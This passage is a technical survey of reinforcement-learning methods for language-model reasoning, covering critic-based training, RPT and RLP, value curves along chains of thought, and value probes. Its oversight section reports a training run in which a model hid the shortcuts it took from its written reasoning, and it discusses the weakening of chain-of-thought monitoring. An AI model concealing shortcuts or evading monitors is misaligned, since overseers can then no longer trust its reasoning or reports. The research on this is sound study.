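Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,200 olympiad problems and tested it on IMO-ProofBench, which has 60 problems, each with its own grading scheme. AC2's average score peaked at 20.57% and GRPO's at 18.50%.

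AC2 passed GRPO's peak with 2.5 times less decoding compute, which is the compute the policy uses to generate tokens. It needed 90 training steps instead of 120, and each step generated fewer tokens. Decoding compute excludes the critic's calls, the grading and the parameter updates, so the saving in total compute may differ. In another comparison, GRPO started from the same kind of stored prefixes but ran every continuation to the end. It did much worse than AC2 for the same decoding compute, so starting from stored prefixes doesn't explain the gain.

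When Wen and colleagues instead counted only the best of 16 attempts at each problem, AC2 and GRPO levelled off at about the same score. AC2 seems to have made the model write good proofs more often, without much extending what it could prove in 16 attempts.

Two changes to the method caused training to fail:

- **Shorter chunks.** With 2,000-token chunks, the score kept pace until step 50, peaked at 16.62% and fell to 13.57% by step 120. The researchers' explanation is that longer chunks are easier to judge. A short chunk may also change the true value by less than the critic's steps of 0.1 can show. But this run also cut the stored traces at every 2,000 tokens, so chunk length may not be the only cause.
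- **No readiness check for each problem.** In this run the program used the critic on every problem as soon as its overall error was low enough. The score fell from 13.56% at step 30 to 13.10% at step 40. A similar run with the check reached 15.33% at step 40, when it was using the critic on only 18% of problems.

Keeping only correct traces in the store improved results at first but worsened them later. Removing the full-length checks on ready problems lowered the peak to 18.66%, still slightly above GRPO's peak.

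#### How good the critic was

At step 80, Wen and colleagues took 256 ready problems, cut a trace for each partway through, and ran 16 continuations to the end. The critic's prediction at the cut differed from the true average grade by 0.211 on average. If the true average grade was 0.5, a typical prediction might be 0.3 or 0.7.

AC2's group averages were much closer, with a mean error of 0.065. Averaging 16 predictions cancels some of the noise, and the critic makes them 10,000 tokens later, when there is less left to predict. Some of the improvement also comes from real grades, because in 91 of the 256 groups every continuation finished within 10,000 tokens, leaving nothing to predict and therefore no error. In the other 165 groups, the mean error was about 0.10.

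Errors in the critic's value at the cut matter less than their size suggests, because they shift the advantages of all possible continuations equally, as a baseline does at λ = 1. One version of AC2 used the critic's prediction at the cut instead of a group average and performed about as well. Errors at the end of a chunk matter more, because they change which continuations the policy learns to favour. The critic-based advantages correlated at only 0.39 with those from final grades, but even a perfect critic's would correlate well below 1, because a single final grade depends partly on luck.

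All of this evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model trained on olympiad proofs. AC2 also must go through the same problems repeatedly, because the readiness check depends on the critic's record on each one. Wen and colleagues call this requirement the method's largest limitation. A developer with enough data to use every problem only once would need another way to decide when the critic is reliable.

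Wen and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way could run beam search over chunks, or a tree search like AlphaGo's, but they didn't try either. A search would use the critic differently from AC2's training, since it would have to choose between particular prefixes, often using a single prediction for each.

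## Reinforcement learning during pre-training: RPT and RLP

AC2's critic learns from graded attempts at olympiad problems, which are scarce compared with ordinary text. In 2025, teams at Microsoft and NVIDIA proposed running reinforcement learning on ordinary text instead. The model writes a chain of thought partway through a document, and the training program rewards the thought if it helps predict what comes next. Every thought gets a score this way, but that may not teach the model to estimate a thought's value.

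### Two meanings of the term

Reinforcement-learning pre-training here means reinforcement learning on ordinary text, where the text's own continuation determines the reward. People sometimes use the term loosely for all the training a model gets before release, including the reinforcement learning on checkable problems that produced R1, but researchers usually call that later stage post-training. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) describe the usual order as next-token prediction on web text (pre-training) followed by reinforcement learning (post-training).

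Similar names also refer to different methods. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies standard GRPO, with checkable problems, to models early in pre-training. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), "pre-train space" refers to the probability a model gives to a piece of reasoning when it isn't shown the question. In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) object even to Microsoft's use of the term "reinforcement pre-training", because Microsoft started from a model that could already follow instructions and reason.

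### RPT: a reward for guessing the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) in June 2025. RPT cuts a document at some point and has the model reason about the next token before predicting it. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. If the text reads "Electric force grows with charge size" and the cut comes before the last word, "size" earns 1 and any other word earns 0, even if it makes sense. The model writes eight chains of thought at each cut, and GRPO compares their rewards.

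Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so the team used a small model to find the hard ones. At each position they measured the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and discarded positions with low entropy.

The experiment was much narrower than ordinary pre-training. It used text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, and it started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly in held-out text from the same collection.

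| Model | Easy positions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| RPT model, reasoning first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

Much of the rise from 3% to 45% probably came from the model learning what the task required. In a separate test, rewording the prompt alone doubled the starting model's accuracy. RPT was only three to four percentage points more accurate than direct prediction, and it could generate thousands of tokens to predict one. Accuracy was still rising after 1,200 training steps.

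RPT also helped on ordinary questions. When both models were allowed to reason, the RPT model scored 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the starting model scored 68.9%. On 200 problems with checkable answers, the RPT model scored 56.3% and the starting model 51.2%. After both received the same further reinforcement learning on other problems, they scored 58.3% and 52.7%.

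Dong and colleagues also continued next-token training on the same mathematical text, and that model scored only 10.7% before the further reinforcement learning and 13.0% after it. This is a weak baseline, since imitating short human solutions may have destroyed the long reasoning the model had learned from R1. A better baseline would be ordinary reinforcement learning on the same competition problems, with rewards for correct final answers. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from predicting tokens and how much from more reinforcement learning on mathematics.

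### RLP: a reward for information gain

RPT gives no credit to a thought that makes the right token more likely but still leads to a wrong guess. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, mostly at NVIDIA, proposed a reward that does:

r = log p(next token | context, thought) − log p̄(next token | context)

Here p is the probability the current model gives the actual next token after writing a thought, and p̄ is the probability a slowly updated copy of the model gives the same token without thinking. If p̄ is 0.2, a thought that raises p to 0.4 gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and a thought that lowers p to 0.1 gets about −0.69.

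The logarithm discourages overconfidence. Suppose two continuations are equally common in the data, and the copy that doesn't think gives each a probability of 0.5. If a thought shifts the model's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, its reward is +0.59 when the favoured continuation appears and −1.61 when the other does, an average of −0.51. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, in general, a thought's average reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error, relative to that copy.

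After every training step, the copy's parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the current model's. A fixed copy would become less and less relevant as a comparison as the model changed, but the difference between the two would tend to vanish if the copy followed the model exactly.

For each context, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens. As in GRPO, the group's average reward is the baseline, so a thought can have a positive advantage even if it made prediction worse. For example, if four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, the average is −0.55, so training makes the last two more likely. Training updates only the probabilities of the thought tokens and includes no ordinary next-token loss.

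In one published example, the model generates a thought after part of a news story about a school ornament competition. The thought is that the article is explaining the rules and the next sentence will probably be about what the winning classes receive. This plan for continuing the article can make the next words easier to predict, even though it doesn't solve a problem.

#### Results with equal compute

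The reward is available at every token, but the experiments used only one randomly chosen token per document. The table compares RLP with ordinary next-token training on the same reasoning dataset, starting from a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Scores are averages over mathematics and science tests.

| Further training | Input tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.19% |
| Next-token prediction, same data | 170 million | 35.01% |
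| Next-token prediction, same compute | 6 billion | 38.04% |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.36% |

RLP kept a lead of 5.3 points when the baseline received 35 times as much text. The compute estimate if anything favors the baseline, because it counts generating a token as equal to training on one, although training takes about three times as much arithmetic. But generation is slow in practice, and an RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a supervised step in a separate timing test.

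The baseline may still have been too weak. Its learning rate never exceeded one millionth, which is common in reinforcement learning but low for next-token training. The baseline run that used the same data as RLP also made only about 28 updates, because its batches held 6 million tokens, while RLP made 200. The baseline run that used the same compute as RLP made about 1,000 updates, so it is the fairer comparison.

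RLP didn't depend on curated reasoning data. Training on web-crawl data gave 42.13%, and training on academic papers gave 41.71%. It did need a high limit on thought length. In another set of runs, a limit of 64 tokens per thought lowered the average score from 34.0% to 11.5%, while a limit of 2,048 raised it to 42.2%. Doubling the limit to 4,096 made almost no difference.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran RPT on the same small model. When both methods rewarded the same number of text tokens, RLP scored 45.95% in mathematics and 38.76% in science, compared with 36.66% and 34.38% for RPT. These results support the finer-grained reward, though the comparison comes from RLP's own developers.

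### How much of the gain survives post-training

These methods are less useful if ordinary post-training would have taught the same things anyway. A third method, RLPT, helps show whether it would have. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), mostly at Tencent, introduce it in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*. The model predicts a whole sentence, either the next one or a missing one in the middle of a passage, and a language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the real text. Like Dong and colleagues, they train with GRPO.

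The table shows each method's lead over its baseline, in percentage points, before and after both models received the same further training. For RPT and RLPT, the further training was reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and for RLP it also included supervised fine-tuning.

| Method and model | Baseline | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, 14 billion parameters | Starting model | 5.1 | 5.6 |
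| RLP, 1.7 billion | Next-token training on the same text | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| RLP, 12 billion | More ordinary pre-training | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| RLPT, 4 billion, AIME 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| RLPT, 4 billion, AIME 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning | 5.3 | 1.3 |

Every lead survived further training, but most shrank by half or more. RPT's did not, but its further training was very short, with 15 passes over 256 problems. In the RLP comparison, post-training raised both models' scores and narrowed the gap between them. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe RLP's gains as compounding with post-training, which is less accurate.

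The gap narrowed most for the 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. RLP on just 250 million tokens raised its average to 61.32%, while a version given more ordinary pre-training scored 42.81%. Post-training alone then raised that version's average to 65.31%. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from abilities that post-training also teaches, such as reasoning at length before answering. When the team sampled several answers to each science question instead of taking the model's most likely one, the post-trained RLP model scored slightly lower than the post-trained model without RLP, at 64.83% compared with 66.86%.

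RLP also raised the scores of two other models: a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 60.66% to 65.00%, and a much earlier Nemotron checkpoint, trained on 4 trillion tokens, from 12.05% to 24.08%. The team didn't report whether those gains remained after post-training.

### Cost and evidence of use

RPT requires generating eight chains of thought to learn from a single position, whereas next-token prediction learns from every token of a document in one pass. If a developer applied RPT to only one token in every thousand, and the thoughts averaged 1,000 tokens, the model would still generate eight tokens for each token of text, or 160 trillion for a corpus of 20 trillion.

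Tian and colleagues call the computation RPT needs on large collections of text "prohibitive". Their alternative starts with easier tokens, shortens the permitted thoughts as training goes on, and uses ordinary next-token prediction for the positions it doesn't select for reasoning. They report better language modelling with 21% of the reasoning length.

Research in 2026 has taken the idea in several directions:

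- Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, at Meta, have a model write the next 128 tokens of a document. A stronger model judges this continuation against the original text and a rewritten version. Their main experiments used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, including runs from scratch.
- *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts RPT to models that reason by repeatedly updating their internal state instead of writing out their thoughts.
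- Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, mix ordinary text with a model's own successful answers in the same training run. In a controlled test with 124 million parameters, this gave higher accuracy for the same total compute than training in separate stages. The rewards came from checkable puzzles, however, not from predicting text.

These papers show that large companies are researching such methods, but not that their main products use them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that the company released eight months after RLP. Its abstract outlines pre-training on 20 trillion tokens, followed by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from several teacher models. The abstract doesn't list RLP among the model's key technologies.

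### Whether the model learns what a thought is worth

RLP's reward measures how much a thought improves the prediction of the next token compared with not thinking, much as an advantage measures the gain from taking a step. This comes close to defining the thought's value for that prediction. But the training program calculates the reward after the thought is finished, using text that the model hasn't seen, whereas a value model has to estimate it in advance.

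Neither RPT nor RLP trains a value function. Both use the group's average reward instead, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that scoring each position separately removes the need for a learned value function. RLP also keeps a slowly updated copy of the model, but this copy predicts the next token rather than the reward, so it is not a critic. The value pre-training in VC-PPO does train a critic, but it is unrelated to pre-training on ordinary text.

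Rewards can also make a model think more without teaching it to judge individual thoughts. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small models to tell whether strings of bits had even or odd parity. In one set-up, a quarter of the training examples showed the working and the rest gave only the answer. After next-token training, the model wrote out the working a quarter of the time and was right whenever it did. Otherwise it guessed, and was right half the time. Working therefore appeared in 40% of its correct responses (0.25 out of 0.625). Training on correct responses alone would raise the share of responses with working from 25% to 40%, then to 57% and 73% in the next two rounds. In the experiments, reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy from chance to 100%. The model only had to write out the working more often, and didn't need to predict which attempts would succeed.

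Even a perfect estimate of RLP's reward would differ from the value of a chain of thought. Suppose a textbook solution to the earlier counting problem reads "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5", and the model must predict "20" from the text before it. Dividing 100 by 5 in the chain of thought makes "20" much easier to predict. Noting that six numbers are divisible by both 3 and 5 hardly helps, although the same remark raised the weak model's chance of a correct final answer from 20% to 60%.

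A model can't calculate its RLP reward at inference because the true next token is unavailable. It could use its confidence after a thought as a substitute, since the entropy of a well-calibrated model's predictions gives the expected prediction error. But this is true of any well-calibrated language model, with or without RLP training.

The wording of the thoughts is no better evidence of an internal estimate than o1's self-questioning was. Dong and colleagues found that the RPT model used a "hypothesis" pattern 161.8% more often when predicting tokens than its starting model did when solving problems, but they detected this pattern by counting phrases such as "probably" and "something like". A direct test would be to train a probe to predict the reward partway through a thought, then check whether it was more accurate after RPT or RLP than before.

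## Measuring how the chance of success changes along a chain of thought

RLP rewards a thought for making the next token easier to predict. One can also measure how a thought affects the final answer by using rollouts to estimate the value at many points along a trace. An accurate critic or probe would reproduce the resulting curve. Two 2026 studies measured such curves on a large scale.

### Rises, falls and sudden jumps

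At Apple, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied six open models in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. Each model wrote 128 responses to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. They kept the responses with correct answers, leaving out problems that a model always solved. They then divided each response into 20 pieces and sampled 128 continuations from each cut.

Bachmann and colleagues prove that keeping only correct traces makes the average curve rise. Suppose the weak model from the counting problem chooses equally often among four openings with values of 0.10, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05. The average is 0.20, which is the value of the problem before the model writes anything. But three-quarters of the successful traces start with the 0.60 opening, so the average value after the opening is 0.47 among successful traces. The other quarter succeed despite an opening that lowered their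 chances.

Individual traces were much less orderly than the average. The table shows the share of correct traces with each feature:

- **Jump:** the value rises by more than 40 percentage points across one piece, not counting the end of the trace.
- **Fall:** the value drops by at least 30 points over any stretch.
- **Late jump:** the value is still below 5% at the second-to-last point.
- **Steady:** the value never drops by more than 10 points from one cut to the next.

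| Model | Reasoning model | Jump | Fall | Late jump | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

The jumps and falls are too large to be noise, but the last column is less reliable. Even if the true value stayed at 0.5 throughout a trace, estimates from 128 rollouts per cut would show a drop of more than 10 points somewhere in about two-thirds of such traces. Bachmann and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models have more erratic curves. That is true compared with the Qwen2.5 models, but the two non-reasoning Llama models were about as erratic as Qwen3-0.6B and more erratic than Qwen3-32B.

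Some changes make sense to a human reader. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to minimise a quantity that depended on the sides of a box. The value rose while the model set up the problem, then fell sharply when the model tried a standard inequality that gives too weak a bound here. The value recovered when the model wrote that two sides could be equal, and rose again when the model found the root of a cubic equation.

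Other changes are harder to explain. The last rise in the same trace came from simple arithmetic, even though the model had already done harder arithmetic reliably. In another problem, a walker's speed and the length of a coffee stop are both unknown. A small Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for the speed, which barely raised the value. Most of the rise came when it put the speed back into an equation to find the length of the stop, which most people would find easier.

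### Right answers that the reasoning doesn't support

Late jumps in value usually came from guesses. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length while the value stayed near zero, then gave the correct answer, 80, which didn't follow from anything before it. The model wrote that its reasoning didn't support the answer.

Such guesses inflate pass@k, which is central to the debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning. When Bachmann and colleagues discounted traces with late jumps, pass@k on the 2025 AIME fell considerably for both Qwen2.5 models. They may have discounted too much, because a late jump can also come from a difficult last step. In programming, where guessing rarely works, late jumps almost disappeared.

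A high value doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Bachmann and colleagues built some traces by sampling several possible next pieces, measuring the value after each and keeping the piece that gave the highest value. The resulting traces were concise, and their value rose almost steadily. But the team points out that with unlimited candidates, this procedure could choose a lucky guess. Once the right answer is in the trace, the chance of success is close to 1, whether or not the model has justified it.

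Checking the reasoning itself requires problems with a known structure. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models only on valid traces for artificial word problems, where a program can check every step. On problems harder than any in the training data, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and used only quantities they had already defined, but computed a value from the wrong quantities, so checking the arithmetic alone would have missed the error.

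### Giving part of a trace to a weaker model

A step that helps one model may also help another. Bachmann and colleagues tested this by having weaker models finish traces that a stronger model had begun. Qwen3-0.6B began to solve AIME problems it had previously failed when given as little as 20% of a trace from Qwen3-32B. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with a very different style, also helped, but less.

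The team ran a similar test on two Qwen2.5 models, using the final solution that a much larger model wrote after thinking. These models also improved quickly, but 20% of a final solution may contain more of the argument than 20% of an exploratory chain of thought, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

The results suggest that part of the difficulty is finding a few key steps, which a weaker model can use even if it would rarely find them on its own. The same prefix can still have a different value for each model.

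### Six patterns of value

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured value at every paragraph break, using 50 rollouts at each. They used 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and ten responses per problem. Most of the data came from Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with thinking mode switched off. They tested thinking mode only on the smallest model and three benchmarks, and removed traces of more than 600 steps, which left 81% of the responses.

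They call a value high if at least 32 of the 50 rollouts reach the answer in question, and sort the traces into six patterns:

- **High throughout:** every value is high.
- **Gradual climb:** the value starts low and ends high, with no single step responsible for half the climb.
- **Sudden climb:** the value starts low and ends high, and one step accounts for at least half the climb.
- **Dip and recover:** the value starts and ends high but isn't high at some point in between.
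- **Reached high but ends low:** the trace loses a promising position.
- **Never high:** no value is high.

Turning on thinking mode raised the share of traces with a high chance of success throughout from 24% to 61%. Moving from the smallest model to the largest, without thinking, raised it from 25% to 39%. Nearly all of the increase came from traces that would otherwise never have had a high chance of success, rather than from more recoveries partway through. The figure for thinking mode is probably too high, since the team removed the longest traces, which are likely to come from hard problems.

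The value at the start of a trace includes the benefit of all the reasoning still to come, so a high starting value doesn't show that the problem is already solved. A model that always works through the counting problem correctly has a value of 1 before it has counted anything, even though it may still need to write out the working. Du and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that thinking and scale help by ensuring that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

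For traces that ended in a wrong answer, the team also measured the chance of reaching that answer. The table shows how the models reached these wrong answers.

| Pattern | Three models, thinking off | Smallest model, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 1–3% | 12.4% |
| Gradual climb | 39–46% | 59% |
| Sudden climb | 48–56% | 24% |

The remaining three patterns together account for about 5% of the thinking model's wrong answers. So the models were rarely headed for a wrong answer from the start. With thinking on, they more often went wrong gradually than at a single step, which makes it harder to identify where the error occurred.

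### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

In one geometry trace, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." This didn't change its chance of reaching the right answer. Later, in a similar remark, it suspected an error in the coordinates of point A. It then found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

To test how well a reader could tell such steps apart, Du and colleagues identified the "consequential" steps, those that changed the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer by more than 10 points. Fifty rollouts per cut are too few to detect a change that small, so they pooled measurements from neighbouring cuts, assuming that this chance stays level between jumps. When they split the rollouts in half, 97–99% of the steps they identified from one half also passed the test on the other. The method is less reliable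 for gradual changes, which it tends to assign to a single step. About 2% of steps were consequential in the smallest model's traces without thinking, and an even smaller share in its traces with thinking.

Four language models then rated the importance of each step from the text. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the highest score the measurement noise allowed. The team also trained critics on measured values from the same kind of traces. The table shows how many of the steps these critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential. The last row gives a rough ceiling by scoring one half of the rollouts against labels from the other half.

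| Who ranked the steps | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 2% | about 2% |
| Trained critics | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Half of the rollouts | about 61% | 72% |

The success on wrong answers may be partly due to an easy clue, since the consequential step was often the one where the model stated its answer. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than good ideas. On right answers, a critic based on a much larger model did little better than one based on the smallest.

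The text may contain the information despite the low scores. The trained critics had to give a number without reasoning first, and Shan and colleagues found that critics that write an analysis are more accurate. Du and colleagues also didn't test human readers.

Words that signal reflection are also a poor guide. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined 13,400 places where eight models had written expressions such as "wait" or "hmm". For each place, they sampled eight continuations that kept the expression and eight that started just before it, with all such expressions banned. Small models used these words often but gained little from them, while larger models gained more. Reflection mainly helped when the model could already reach the right answer from that point. When it couldn't, relevant outside information helped much more than a prompt to reconsider.

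### Consequences for oversight

Many developers use language models to review chains of thought, either to score steps during training or to look for misconduct. Suppose a reviewer has 10,000 steps from correct traces, of which about 200 are consequential, and has time to examine 50. If one of the trained critics chose the 50, only four to eight would be consequential. The reviewer would read many steps that only looked important and miss nearly all the ones that decided the outcomes.

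The models that produced these traces had not been trained on such a reviewer's scores. Training on those scores can make the text less informative, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

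According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46.

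The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. A process reward model that scores steps by how they look could create a similar incentive.

Monitoring may become harder even without this mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can reason more without writing anything down and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies, but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

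### Why a change in value is not a cause

Rollouts measure what the policy would probably do next, which can differ from what produced a particular answer. Suppose a model always multiplies two large numbers correctly when it writes out the working. The working has an advantage of zero because every continuation would include it, but the model might fail without it. Bachmann and colleagues therefore warn that a model can't necessarily skip the steps where the curve is flat.

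Du and colleagues accept the distinction between advantage and necessity. Advantage shows where a trace did better or worse than the policy usually does from that point, while a step's necessity depends on what would have happened without it. One can test necessity by resampling the step and keeping only replacements with a different meaning. This works poorly when the model nearly always writes the same thing, since few samples remain. The comparison by Lee and colleagues comes closer to a causal test because both sets of continuations start from the same place and differ in whether the model may use expressions of doubt. But it measures only the average effect of those expressions and can't establish what produced any one answer.

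Changing the prompt can help explain why a curve is flat. Du and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen3 model, with thinking on, 100 stories whose authors online readers had judged to be in the wrong. Without a hint, the model sided with the author 37% of the time. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, this rose to 95%, and the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. With the hint, the model usually wrote a full deliberation that hardly affected its verdict. The rollouts showed this, but identifying the hint as the reason required comparing the two prompts.

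## Value estimates inside the model's hidden states

Rollouts measure a trace's chance of success, but they can't show whether the model itself represents that chance. Researchers look for such an estimate in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at every token. Some train probes to predict success from these numbers. Others test whether the model uses the numbers by changing them and observing what it writes next.

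### Why a good policy might encode values

Reinforcement learning theory offers one reason to expect a value estimate inside a policy. Suppose a policy maximises its expected reward plus τ times its entropy, which is a bonus for spreading probability over several options. The best possible policy then satisfies

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Q(s,a) is the value after taking step a from prefix s, so Q(s,a) − V(s) is the step's advantage. The smaller τ is, the more strongly the policy favours the best step. If τ is 0.2 and two openings have Q-values of 0.60 and 0.20, the policy picks the first about 7.4 times as often as the second, because e^(0.4/0.2) ≈ 7.4. Q and V both assume ideal choices from then on and include the entropy bonus, so they differ somewhat from the chances of success that rollouts measure.

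Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) use this equation in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* to motivate their search for value estimates in language models, offering it as an intuition rather than a proof. The policy's probabilities at a given prefix depend only on differences between Q-values, so openings worth 0.90 and 0.50 would lead to the same choices as openings worth 0.60 and 0.20. A network could therefore choose perfectly between steps, including whether to write "wait" as the next token, without representing how well the trace is going overall.

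Real models also satisfy the assumption only approximately. They first learn to imitate text, where a phrase may be likely because it is common rather than because it leads to a reward, and reinforcement learning stops long before it reaches the ideal policy. Under that policy, the advantages along a trace would add up to the final reward minus the value of the problem before any reasoning, so all correct traces for a problem would be equally probable. Real models give much higher probability to correct traces in ordinary prose than to equally correct ones in strange wording.

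### Predicting whether an answer is right

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" and checks it, so one trace can contain many intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces from six open models at words like "wait" and had Gemini judge whether the answer in each piece was correct. They trained small probes to predict that judgement from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. Many of the best probes were linear, which means they only computed a weighted sum of the hidden state's values.

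The usual score for such a probe is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and most of the probes scored above 0.7 on problems like those they were trained on. The table shows how well probes for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, transferred among three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and a set of logic puzzles (KnowLogic).

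| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Calibration transferred less well. If a probe is well calibrated, answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct about 80% of the time. When the training and test problems came from the same source, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.01 to 0.14 across the six models. When Llama probes trained on another source were tested on AIME, they could still rank the answers, but the gap grew to between 0.25 and 0.31.

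These probes predict whether the current answer is right, not the trace's value, which also depends on whether the model would later catch a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. On MATH, the Llama probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. However, about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would have been about 77% accurate. Many pieces also repeat an earlier answer from the trace. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found that 84% to 89% of traces from three 32-billion-parameter models proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it five to nine times on average. When a probe makes a prediction "before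 the answer", the model may often have already written that answer earlier in the trace.

#### Stopping early

Even so, the probe was useful for deciding when to stop. Zhang and colleagues ended each trace at the first intermediate answer whose predicted chance of being right passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.85, the Llama model used 24% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. At 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

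Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but don't fully use that information. The token savings show that the model kept writing after its hidden states contained good evidence that it was right. But this model was trained to imitate R1's traces, including their repeated checks, and was not rewarded for stopping sooner. A model with a good estimate but no training to save tokens would also keep writing.

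### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues trained their probes to predict value itself using temporal-difference learning, which minimises the squared changes between successive predictions. These changes are essentially the δ_t that generalised advantage estimation adds up. In the earlier counting trace that failed after predictions of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, the last change was −0.90. Temporal-difference learning would lower the last prediction, and further rounds would carry the correction back to the earlier ones. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had already reported signs of this kind of learning inside Llama 3 70B, but as a way for the model to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

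To find which parts of the hidden state the probe needed, Xu and colleagues ranked its inputs by the size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC stayed fairly level even when only about 1% of the inputs remained, a few dozen out of several thousand. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons", although each is just one position in the hidden state. A value is a single number, so it isn't surprising that a few positions can carry it. The other 99% may still contain information about value.

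The table shows how well several methods predicted a model's success before it had written anything. The averages cover four small models and two benchmarks, MATH500 (mathematics problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the whole hidden state | 0.60 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.52 |
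| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

Question length alone performed nearly as well as the value neurons, and for the smallest model it did better on both benchmarks. The figures for the value neurons also use the best-performing level of pruning, so they may be slightly inflated.

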